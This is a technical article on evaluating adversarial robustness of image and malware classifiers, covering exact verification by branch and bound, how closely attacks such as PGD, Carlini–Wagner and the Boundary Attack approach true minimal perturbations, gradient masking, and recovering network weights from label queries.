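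The region search solves one activation pattern at a time, whereas a mixed-integer solver searches over all of them, using a procedure called branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and it gives a lower bound because it allows every solution the real problem does. If the bound is too low to be conclusive, the solver splits the problem in two, making some neuron active in one half and inactive in the other, and calculates a bound for each half. It discards any part whose lower bound exceeds the size of the best perturbation found so far.

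The earlier two-ReLU classifier, m = 2 − relu(x₁) − 3·relu(x₂ − 1), shows how the bounds converge. Following the gradient from (0.5, 0.5) gave a perturbation of length 1.5, so the solver only needs to search inputs with both coordinates between −1 and 2. With both neurons relaxed, the lower bound is 0. Splitting on the second neuron gives a bound of 1.5 where it is inactive and 0.81 where it is active. Splitting the active case on the first neuron raises the bound to 0.949 where that neuron is active and 1.269 where it is inactive. These cases cover every possible perturbation, and the smallest bound among them is 0.949. An actual perturbation has that length, so it is minimal.

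Tight values of l and u matter a great deal. If both have the same sign, the neuron is stable (always active or always inactive) and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough bounds with interval arithmetic, then refine them with linear programs only where this could help. On one MNIST network, they needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image with bounds for images within 0.1 of the original, and 58 seconds with bounds that held for all valid images.

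### How large a network can be

The number of unstable neurons predicts the solving time better than the total number of neurons does. The table shows results from Tjeng and colleagues for three MNIST networks at an L-infinity limit of 0.1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, provably trained | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
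| Large, provably trained | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

Their largest network, a residual network for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 units, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of images. However, the training that made this network easy to verify also left it misclassifying 73 per cent of unperturbed images.

These runs only decide whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance. Repeating them in a binary search gives the minimum, and ten runs narrow a range of 0.1 to about 0.0001. Runs at larger distances take longer because more neurons become unstable.

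Mixed-integer solving still scales poorly. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi et al., 2026) found that a mixed-integer solver's running time on CIFAR-10 grew almost exponentially with the number of binary variables. Above about 120 variables, it typically took a hundred times as long as the paper's own local solver, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The local solver's task is easier because it finds a good adversarial candidate without proving that no better one exists.

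The leading exact verifiers now use branch and bound with a faster way of calculating bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains how one of them, α,β-CROWN, passes bounds through the network layer by layer and uses multipliers to account for the splits. Because α,β-CROWN doesn't need a linear program for each subproblem, a GPU can process thousands of subproblems at once.

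α,β-CROWN won the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. The competition's problems included CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. These sizes show what the organisers set, not what the tools solved, and some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change. One set of problems, designed to test verifiers on vision transformers, used two CIFAR-10 networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

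### Attacks measured against exact minima

Croce and Hein checked four attacks on two MNIST networks, one with 50 hidden neurons and one with 65. For the first 50 test images, they divided the L2 length of each attack's perturbation by the length of the exact minimum, which they computed with mixed-integer programming. L-BFGS is an early gradient-based attack named after the optimiser it uses.

| Attack | 50 neurons: mean ratio | Worst | 65 neurons: mean ratio | Worst |
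|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

The region search found the exact minimum every time. Carlini–Wagner was close on average, but its worst perturbations were about 45 per cent longer than the minimum. On the smaller network, Carlini–Wagner came close to the minimum for about 70 per cent of images and was noticeably worse on the rest. L-BFGS was the worst attack on one network and the second best on the other, so even an exact check on one network is little help in predicting how an attack will rank on another.

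The region search's perfect score also has limits. An attack that misses the minimum on 5 per cent of images would still have about an 8 per cent chance of matching it on all 50. The networks were also tiny. On networks with at least 1,024 hidden neurons, Carlini–Wagner sometimes found much smaller perturbations than the region search did. Croce and Hein could not repeat the exact check on these larger networks because their implementation of the solver already needed more than 1,000 seconds per image on the tiny ones, compared with two seconds or less for the region search.

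Tjeng and colleagues checked PGD in a similar way. They determined the exact robust accuracy of four small convolutional networks on the full MNIST test set. The networks had the same design, but each was trained for a different L-infinity limit.

| Limit | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

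PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly exact at a perturbation limit of 0.1 but almost ten percentage points too high at 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's true minimum perturbation was close to the limit, presumably because few adversarial inputs then lie within it.

Li and colleagues report much worse results for PGD. They looked for the smallest margin between two logits within a fixed distance, and PGD found it in only 42 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases at a limit of 0.03 and 21 per cent at 0.01. But they counted PGD as failing whenever it found no misclassified input. Some of those images may have had no adversarial example within the limit, so the figures probably understate PGD's performance.

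### Lower bounds from relaxed networks

If exact solving takes too long, an evaluator can solve only the relaxed problem. This gives a lower bound on the margin within a given distance. If that bound is positive, no perturbation within that distance can change the label. The largest distance at which this holds is a lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation.

Such bounds can be loose. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with the exact minimum for targeted attacks on small MNIST networks. Under L-infinity, the best bound was less than half the true minimum, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. Even if an attack had found the true minimum, an evaluator with only the bound could not have ruled out a perturbation half that size.

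Newer methods have the same difficulty at larger distances. On ten MNIST images, Li and colleagues found that α-CROWN, which does no splitting, gave a lower bound on the margin that was on average 0.47 too low at a distance limit of 0.01 and 35.5 too low at 0.1.

### The lower bound for ABS

Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound from the score of the digit classifier ABS, even though ABS isn't an ordinary ReLU network. As before, the score for digit c is the largest value of −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − K(z) over all latent vectors z, where G_c is the decoder and K is the penalty.

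Let y be the original digit and r the distance from the image x to its reconstruction as a y. A perturbation of length ε can increase this distance to at most r + ε. The model could keep the same latent vector, z*, so the score for y is at least

−(r + ε)²/(2σ²) − K(z*).

For a rival digit c, let d be the distance from x to the nearest image its decoder can draw. The perturbation can reduce this distance to no less than d − ε. If K₀ is the smallest possible penalty, the rival's score is at most

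−(d − ε)²/(2σ²) − K₀.

The label cannot change while the first expression is larger than the second. Setting them equal cancels the ε² terms and gives

ε = (d − r)/2 − σ²(K(z*) − K₀)/(d + r).

The lower bound is the smallest such ε over all rival digits, or zero if that is negative. The formula in the paper differs slightly and seems to contain misprints. If the image is at distance 3 from its own reconstruction and distance 5 from the nearest rival image, the bound is 1, minus the correction for the penalty.

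The derivation assumes that one perturbation can move x directly away from y's reconstruction and directly towards the rival's, which is possible only if x lies on the straight line between them. If the two directions are at right angles in this example and the penalties are equal, the nearest point equally far from both reconstructions is at distance 1.37 instead of 1. The derivation also uses the lowest possible penalty for the rival and doesn't account for the model finding a better latent vector for y, so the true minimum is usually larger than the bound.

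This bound averages 0.69 over the MNIST test set, while the smallest perturbations that attacks found have a median of 2.3. Schott and colleagues reported a mean for the bound to compare it with an earlier guarantee of 0.48 for another network. The mean for the attacks would be infinite if all of them failed on even one image. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, but these suggest a gap of roughly a factor of three between the proven bound and the perturbations found. Comparing the bound with the smallest perturbation found for each image would show the uncertainty much better.

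The guarantee also depends on finding d exactly. If the latent search misses the rival image nearest to x, d is too large and the bound may be false. Schott and colleagues argue that such a miss is unlikely because the latent space is small and smooth, and because they also sample it by brute force. Repeating the search with ten random seeds changed the average by only about 0.005, so the search is consistent, although every run could still miss the same point.

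### Signs of an unfinished search

For most large networks, an evaluator can judge whether a perturbation is close to minimal only from the attacks' own results. If the distance keeps falling with more queries or restarts, the earlier perturbation was not minimal. But the average distance can level off while individual images still improve. When Croce and Hein reran the region search on the 79 images where it had done worst, the fifth run improved the average by less than 1 per cent but improved one image's result by 46 per cent.

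A search can also stop before it reaches the global minimum. When the Boundary Attack converges, small steps toward the original input no longer produce adversarial examples, but that is true at any local minimum.

Running an attack from several starting points is a useful test, because if the resulting perturbations differ in length, the longer ones cannot be minimal. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and it reached two different perturbations of similar length, which they took as evidence that the attack is stable. The similar lengths are encouraging, but ten runs cannot rule out a shorter perturbation that is hard to reach from random noise.

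### RamBoAttack and local minima

Targeted attacks depend much more on where they start. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) defined a "hard case" as a pair of original and starting images for which an attack stays above a chosen L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, they found many pairs for which an attack was still above 0.9 after 50,000 queries. In one case, where the goal was to have a car classified as a dog, the attacks that estimate gradients stopped improving, even with 100,000 queries. Starting from a different picture of a dog improved the result for those attacks but worsened it for the Boundary Attack.

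They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has two inputs and the decision boundary

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³.

Points above this curve belong to the target class. The curve has two valleys, separated by a ridge at z₁ = 1. An attack that descends into the wrong valley has to cross the ridge to reach the other, which can mean moving away from the original input. Vo and colleagues ran three attacks 100,000 times each from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the minimum, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5 per cent of runs. All three could find it from other starting points. Thousands of runs can therefore give the same wrong answer if they all start from the same point.

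According to Vo and colleagues, such attacks can stall because the search is in a local minimum or because the gradient is so small that its estimate is mostly noise. Using more queries per estimate can reduce the noise but doesn't help an attack leave a local minimum.

Their remedy, RamBoAttack, runs HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT until progress slows, then switches to a search called BlockDescent:

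1. Pick several small square blocks of the image at random, each in one colour channel.
2. Move every pixel value in those blocks by a fixed amount towards the original image.
3. If the result is closer to the original, query it, and keep it if it still has the target label.
4. After covering the whole image, reduce the amount and repeat.

When BlockDescent slows down too, Sign-OPT refines the result. Changing a few blocks at a time lets the attack make larger local changes than a small step across the whole image would. On the two-input example, RamBoAttack reached or came close to the minimum in all 100,000 runs.

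On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack at distances of 0.9 to 1.1, with the same budget of 50,000 queries. Most of the hard cases at those distances were therefore due to failures of the earlier attacks, not to the classifier's robustness. At a distance of 0.7, RamBoAttack only halved the number of hard cases. The remaining cases might have larger true minima, or RamBoAttack might be stuck on them too. Vo and colleagues also report averages alongside medians, because medians hide hard cases.

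### What combining attacks reveals

If other attacks find a smaller perturbation for an image than the best single attack did, that attack had not found the minimum. When Schott and colleagues attacked ABS under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 13 per cent, and all the attacks together reduced it to 8 per cent. The strongest attack had therefore missed an adversarial example within the limit on about one image in 20.

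If combining attacks doesn't find smaller perturbations, that is weaker evidence, especially when the attacks are similar. Under L0, combining attacks did not reduce the median perturbation size for an ordinary MNIST network, but the only attacks were salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack, which starts from the same noise.

### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks found. It uses these to draw a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, then compares it with the curve for a single attack. Let A be the area under the single attack's curve, A* the area under the combined curve, ρ the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the size at which the combined curve reaches zero. The single attack's score on one model, called local optimality,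 is

(ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known perturbation on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. Global optimality is the average over several models.

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the best known distances are 0.5 and 1.0. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 1.0 and A* is 0.75. An attack that finds distances of 0.6 and 1.0 has an area of 0.8, so it scores 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent.

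The score is useful because it covers all perturbation sizes and counts failures. However, it is not a ratio of distances, and a single very robust image can raise it a lot. If the example also had a third image, and the attack matched its best known distance of 10, the attack's score would be 99.5 per cent even though its perturbation of the first image would be 20 per cent too long. Cinà and colleagues designed the score to penalise attacks less on more robust models, but this makes a score near 100 per cent hard to interpret without the distances.

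On CIFAR-10, the highest global scores were 98.4 per cent under L0, 93.2 under L1, 92.9 under L2 and 97.6 under L-infinity. All are below 100, so even the best attack under each norm missed some perturbation that another attack found.

The more serious weakness is that nobody has proved that the combined result used as the reference is minimal, which is why Cinà and colleagues call it "empirically-optimal". The scores would be the same even if the true minimum were half the best known distance on every image. A new attack that found those smaller perturbations would lower the scores of all the others.

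AttackBench's 102 implementations are also versions of only 20 attacks, all gradient-based, and each had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. If a model masks its gradients, they may all miss the same perturbations. APGD's 96 per cent on the network that keeps only its largest activations therefore means only that it nearly matched the best gradient-based results there, which might themselves be far from minimal. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks, which would test this directly.

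## What black-box and white-box results say when they disagree

The best-documented disagreement between black-box and white-box attacks involves the Madry MNIST network. Madry and colleagues trained it against L-infinity perturbations of size 0.3, but it also seemed hard to attack under L2. According to Schott and colleagues, the original paper reported a median L2 distance above 5. In their own tests, an L2 version of PGD found adversarial images at a median distance of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, found them at 1.4. The best attacks on an ordinary network had a median of 1.1, so most of the Madry network's apparent L2 robustness came from attacks missing nearby adversarial images.

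The table lists median L2 distances for this network. Brendel and colleagues measured the distances for Carlini–Wagner, DDN and Brendel–Bethge in 2019, and the rest come from Schott and colleagues.

| Attack | What guides the search | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Gradients | 9.0 |
| PGD, L2 version | Gradients | 4.8 |
| Transfer | A surrogate's gradients | 3.7 |
| PGD, L2 version | Gradients estimated from scores | 3.4 |
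| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | 3.24 |
| Pointwise Attack | Labels | 1.9 |
| DDN | Gradients | 1.59 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.4 |
| Brendel–Bethge | Gradients at the decision boundary | 1.15 |

The two label-only attacks found smaller perturbations than most of the gradient-based attacks, but the smallest came from a gradient-based attack that moves along the decision boundary. The network's gradients are therefore misleading in some places and useful in others.

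Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 500 images at several L2 distances. The table gives their results in per cent.

| L2 distance | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 88.6 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 93.2 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 81.2 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 91.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 75.8 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 90.4 | 0.4 |
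| 3.0 | 65.8 | 6.4 | 46.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Accuracy falls to 50 per cent at a distance of about 2.8 under Carlini–Wagner, 2.1 under PGD with 10,000 starts and 1.25 under the region search. The region search roughly agrees with two very different searches, the Boundary Attack at 1.4 and the Brendel–Bethge attack at 1.15. Its figure may still be too high, because it tried only five of the nine wrong digits. Adversarial training helped a little under L2, since the region search reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 47 per cent at 1.0 and 8 per cent at 1.5.

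### Whether the studies attacked the same weights

Schott and colleagues used a trained model that Madry and colleagues released for a public attack challenge. Croce and colleagues used the challenge's "secret" model and report that an earlier study with 11 attacks tested the same one. That study's robust accuracy of 35 per cent at a distance of 1.5 matches the figure from Schott's group, so Schott's and Croce's groups almost certainly attacked the same weights. Brendel and colleagues used the official implementation from Foolbox's collection of models but did not specify the weights. Jonas Rauber co-authored all three groups' papers, so a mismatch is less likely, but the studies are not fully independent.

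Any mismatch would affect only comparisons between studies. Each study ran all its attacks on the same weights and still found a large disagreement: 4.8 against 1.4, 3.24 against 1.15, and 74.8 per cent against 25.8 per cent.

### How a thresholding layer hides small perturbations

Madry and colleagues found that the first layer of their network had learned to threshold pixels. Each filter still in use computes relu(αx − β) from a single pixel x, so its output and derivative are both zero for any pixel darker than β/α.

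Suppose the threshold is 0.3. An L-infinity attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push any black pixel above it. An L2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 norm of 1.0, and turning two white has a norm of 1.41, about the same as the Boundary Attack's median. But most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so their derivatives are zero at the original image, and the gradient doesn't show which ones are worth changing.

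Random restarts hardly help. A perturbation of length 1.5 spread over 784 pixels typically changes each one by about 0.05. If 600 pixels are black, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that any of them starts above 0.3 in any of 10,000 random restarts.

The label-only attacks avoid this problem because they start from noisy images in which many pixels are already above the threshold. The region search and the Brendel–Bethge attack have the same advantage because they start from images of other digits. Estimating gradients from scores also cut DeepFool's median from 9.0 to 5.1, an improvement one would expect if some test changes were large enough to cross the threshold. However, DDN starts from the original image and still reached 1.59, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

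Results under other norms fit this account. The Pointwise Attack had to change a median of only 4 pixels to fool the Madry network, compared with 9 for an ordinary network, so the defended network was less robust under L0. Turning four black pixels white is a perturbation of L2 size 2, close to the attack's L2 median of 1.9.

Under L-infinity, the norm used in training, very different attacks give nearly the same accuracy. At a limit of 0.3, the best gradient-based attacks and the transfer attack each left 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, and all the attacks together left 88 per cent. Accuracy falls steeply just beyond 0.3. At 0.33, Brendel and colleagues measured 60 per cent under PGD and 49 per cent under their own attack.

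The Brendel–Bethge attack had the best L2 result but did badly under L0. Its L0 version changed a median of 56 pixels, 14 times as many as the Pointwise Attack. If the two studies used the same weights, the Pointwise Attack, a simple label-only search, beat a sophisticated white-box attack on the network where that attack had done so well under L2.

### What a black-box win shows

A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so a black-box distance of 1.4 against a white-box distance of 4.8 means that the white-box search was poor.

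Evaluators can check a gradient-based attack by running a gradient-free attack on the same images and comparing the perturbation sizes image by image. If the gradient-free attack finds a smaller perturbation for an image, the gradient-based attack missed the minimum for that image, even if it does better on average.

A white-box search can fail for reasons other than masked gradients, so a stronger black-box result does not prove that the model masks its gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a defence whose original evaluation reported 60 per cent robust accuracy. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1 per cent or less. In another evaluation, the attack had not targeted the defence's detector of adversarial images. An attack on both the classifier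 and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12. PGD-based attacks broke both defences, so their gradients were usable.

To find the cause, an evaluator can change one part of the white-box attack at a time, such as the loss, the step size or the number of steps. The evaluator can also start the gradient-based attack from the adversarial image that the black-box attack found. If this reduces the distance further, the gradients are usable near the boundary and the original starting point was probably the problem. If it makes no progress, either the gradients are useless there too or the black-box attack has already reached a minimum.

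### Why a black-box loss shows little

The test does not work in reverse, because both results are only upper bounds on the minimum distance. If a gradient-based attack finds a distance of 3 and a label-only attack finds 4, the true minimum could still be 0.5.

The Madry network shows how badly this inference can fail. At an L2 distance of 1.5, the transfer attack left 94 per cent accuracy, the gradient-based PGD attack left 88 per cent, and the Boundary Attack left only 37 per cent. An evaluator who had run only the first two would have seen the white-box attack do better and might have concluded that the gradients were fine.

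A query-based attack can be just as misleading. Schott and colleagues tested a network that rounds each pixel to black or white. The median perturbation size was 3.3 for the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's output labels, 2.8 for a one-step attack with estimated gradients, and 0.9 for the best attack. The Boundary Attack was too weak to reveal that the one-step attack had failed to find near-minimal perturbations.

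When a black-box attack does worse than a white-box one, the result is more informative if the black-box attack was strong enough to have won. An evaluator can check this by increasing the query budget until the results stop improving, and by running the same attack on an undefended model. Another check is the planted-example test, which works for any type of attack, including label-only ones. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to find at least 95 per cent of the planted examples. If a black-box attack can't find them, its failure on the real defence is no evidence against masking. The test needs careful calibration, because even a good attack can miss a planted example that lies very close to the edge of its misclassified region.

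### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

AutoAttack consists of two versions of APGD, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which is score-based. Under L-infinity, Square Attack first raises or lowers pixel values in vertical stripes by the full limit ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original, and keeps the change if the original class's lead over its rivals shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries and runs Square Attack only on images that survived the three gradient-based attacks. If Square Attack succeeds on many of those images, the gradient-based results are unreliable.

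Square Attack is a good check on gradient-based attacks because its large changes to the input can cross flat regions of the loss where those attacks stall. Like other score-based attacks, it can often succeed even when rounding, ripples in the loss or iterative inference make gradients unreliable.

Comparing gradient-based attacks can also show that one of them has failed. On one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, robust accuracy was 32 per cent under the original PGD attack, 8 per cent under APGD and 0.7 per cent under FAB. But if a defence makes all three attacks fail, it needs a different kind of check.

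Square Attack relies on scores, so it can still fail when probabilities saturate or a defender falsifies the scores. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a published defence that alters the logits to misdirect score-based attacks while preserving accuracy. An evaluator facing such a defence should also run a label-only attack, which doesn't use the logits.

Square Attack is also easy to adapt to new tasks. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) applied AutoAttack to models that give each segment of a video a single anomaly score. They had to replace the losses that guide APGD and FAB, and drop a loss that needs at least three logits. They left Square Attack as it was, since it only needs to compare the model's score before and after each change to the input.

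### How black-box attacks perform on strong defences

Black-box attacks usually do much worse than AutoAttack on well-defended models. Djilani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The table gives percentage success rates on five adversarially trained networks. SignFlip is a label-only attack, and the last column gives the best transfer attack that used a single ordinary surrogate.

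| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Square Attack succeeded between a third and two fifths as often as AutoAttack, so the comparison test can miss gradient masking. Suppose a network has the same adversarial examples as Swin-L, but masking cuts the gradient-based attacks' success rate from 26 per cent to 10. Square Attack, at its usual rate of 8.7 per cent, would still succeed less often than they do, so the overall rates would not reveal the masking. Comparing results image by image would help, because Square Attack might break some images that the gradient-based attacks missed.

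Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks is a good proxy for robustness to black-box attacks, and their results support this for attackers with realistic budgets. They also call the effect of doubling the number of queries negligible, which is only partly true. In a separate test on an adversarially trained network, doubling the queries raised the success rate of BASES, which combines surrogates with queries, only from 13.8 to 14.1 per cent. But the success rate of TREMBA, another combined attack, rose from 32.7 to 37.8 per cent.

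The success of a transfer attack can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against Swin-L, GHOST succeeded on 0.5 per cent of images with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2 per cent with a robust one. Robust surrogates also raised the success rate of BASES from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent, but lowered it from 81 to 18 per cent on an undefended ResNet-50. A transfer attack may therefore fail simply because the surrogate is a poor match for the target.

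Black-box and white-box attacks can also rank defences differently without either attack failing. One defence in the study combines a robust network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it less often than against any other defence, but seven of the black-box attacks did better against it than against older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani's group suggests this is because ordinary surrogates resemble the ordinary network in the combination.

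### Small query budgets and failed transfers

Some recent papers treat a failed black-box attack as evidence that a model does not mask its gradients. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) does this for a defended malware detector that reads 2,381 features of a Windows program. The defence rounds these features to 8, 6 or 4 bits, depending on the classifier's uncertainty. It estimates the uncertainty by running the classifier ten times with random neurons switched off, and gives a second classifier more weight when the uncertainty is high. Rounding and randomness are both known causes of gradient masking.

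Gradient-based attacks succeeded 31 to 37 per cent of the time. Square Attack succeeded on 24.3 per cent of samples with at most 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack on 18.7 per cent with at most 3,000. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that the consistency of these results indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. But black-box attacks normally do worse than gradient-based ones, whether or not a model masks its gradients.

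HopSkipJumpAttack was also a poor choice for this defence. Three thousand queries allow only about 11 iterations, and the defence interferes with each of them. At a distance of 1, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the recommended probe changes each feature by about 0.000009. Even 8-bit rounding uses steps of 0.004, so each probe would alter the rounded values of only about four features. Random labels also disrupt the attack's binary search. An attack with longer probes and a search designed for random labels, such as PopSkipJump, would be a fairer test. Running it on the undefended detector too would provide a baseline, which the table of black-box results lacks.

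Their more relevant check was an attack that sends a straight-through gradient past the rounding and averages over ten random draws. It succeeded on 31.5 per cent of samples but was limited to 50 queries, which is only five steps if each draw counts as a query. They also attribute the defence's good results against Carlini–Wagner to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which is close to a description of gradient masking. The defence may still provide some real robustness, but we can't tell from these tests how much.

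Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, rely partly on failed transfer. They attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. Ten steps of PGD reduced the detector's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, although the detector still reported more than 70 per cent as many objects as before. APGD, a stronger attack, left a slightly higher score of 0.056 after 100 steps, and a stronger attack doing less damage is a common warning sign of masking.

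They reject that explanation partly because perturbations made on other models had no effect on this detector. They argue that transfer attacks should have beaten white-box ones if its gradients were masked. But transfer also depends on the surrogate, and spiking detectors with different designs may be poor surrogates for this one. They ran no query-based attacks.

Their other evidence is mixed. Adding a term to the loss that targets the neurons' internal state increased the damage only on this detector, but the increase was equivalent to about 0.013 in accuracy, while the detector's accuracy without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Additional PGD steps removed more and more detections, which is more persuasive because it shows that the gradients kept guiding the attack. The attack's loss was the total confidence of all detections, not accuracy, so a stronger attack could lower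 the loss further without doing more damage to accuracy, which would explain the APGD result without masking. Their main finding, that a detector can fail while still reporting many objects, holds whether or not masking occurred, because the PGD attack succeeded.

### Recovering a network's weights from its labels

An attacker with black-box access may be able to gain white-box access by working out the model's weights. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters using about 3 million queries, but their method needed exact logits.

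Labels can be enough to recover a ReLU network because its decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a hidden neuron switches on or off. The change in direction at a bend carries information about that neuron's weights. In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues used labels alone to recover networks with up to four hidden neurons. Their queries grew polynomially with network size, but their computing time grew exponentially. Later that year, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues made both polynomial. They recovered a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and nearly a million parameters.

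A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. An attacker needs about 3,000 more boundary points to measure the exact direction of one flat piece for an image with 3,072 pixel values. At 40 queries per binary search, that is over 120,000 queries, more than most label-only attacks use on an entire image. Measuring one direction for each of the 832 neurons this way would take about 100 million queries. This is worthwhile only if the attacker plans to reuse the weights on many images.

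In principle, a black-box attacker can have nearly the same information about a ReLU network as a white-box attacker, and the two differ mainly in how much work it takes to get it. In practice the distinction still matters, because the methods for recovering a network assume that it is a fully connected ReLU network with a known design, that inputs can be very precise, and that labels never vary for a given input. A service that accepts only 8-bit images or adds random noise violates those assumptions. The largest network recovered is also small by current standards. ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters, and Swin-L has 197 million.

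Recovering the weights would let an attacker run the region search or any gradient-based attack without further queries to the target. But an accurate copy also has the original's misleading gradients. An attacker who recovered the Madry network and ran the L2 version of PGD would expect a median distance of about 4.8, while the Boundary Attack could have reached 1.4 without the weights.
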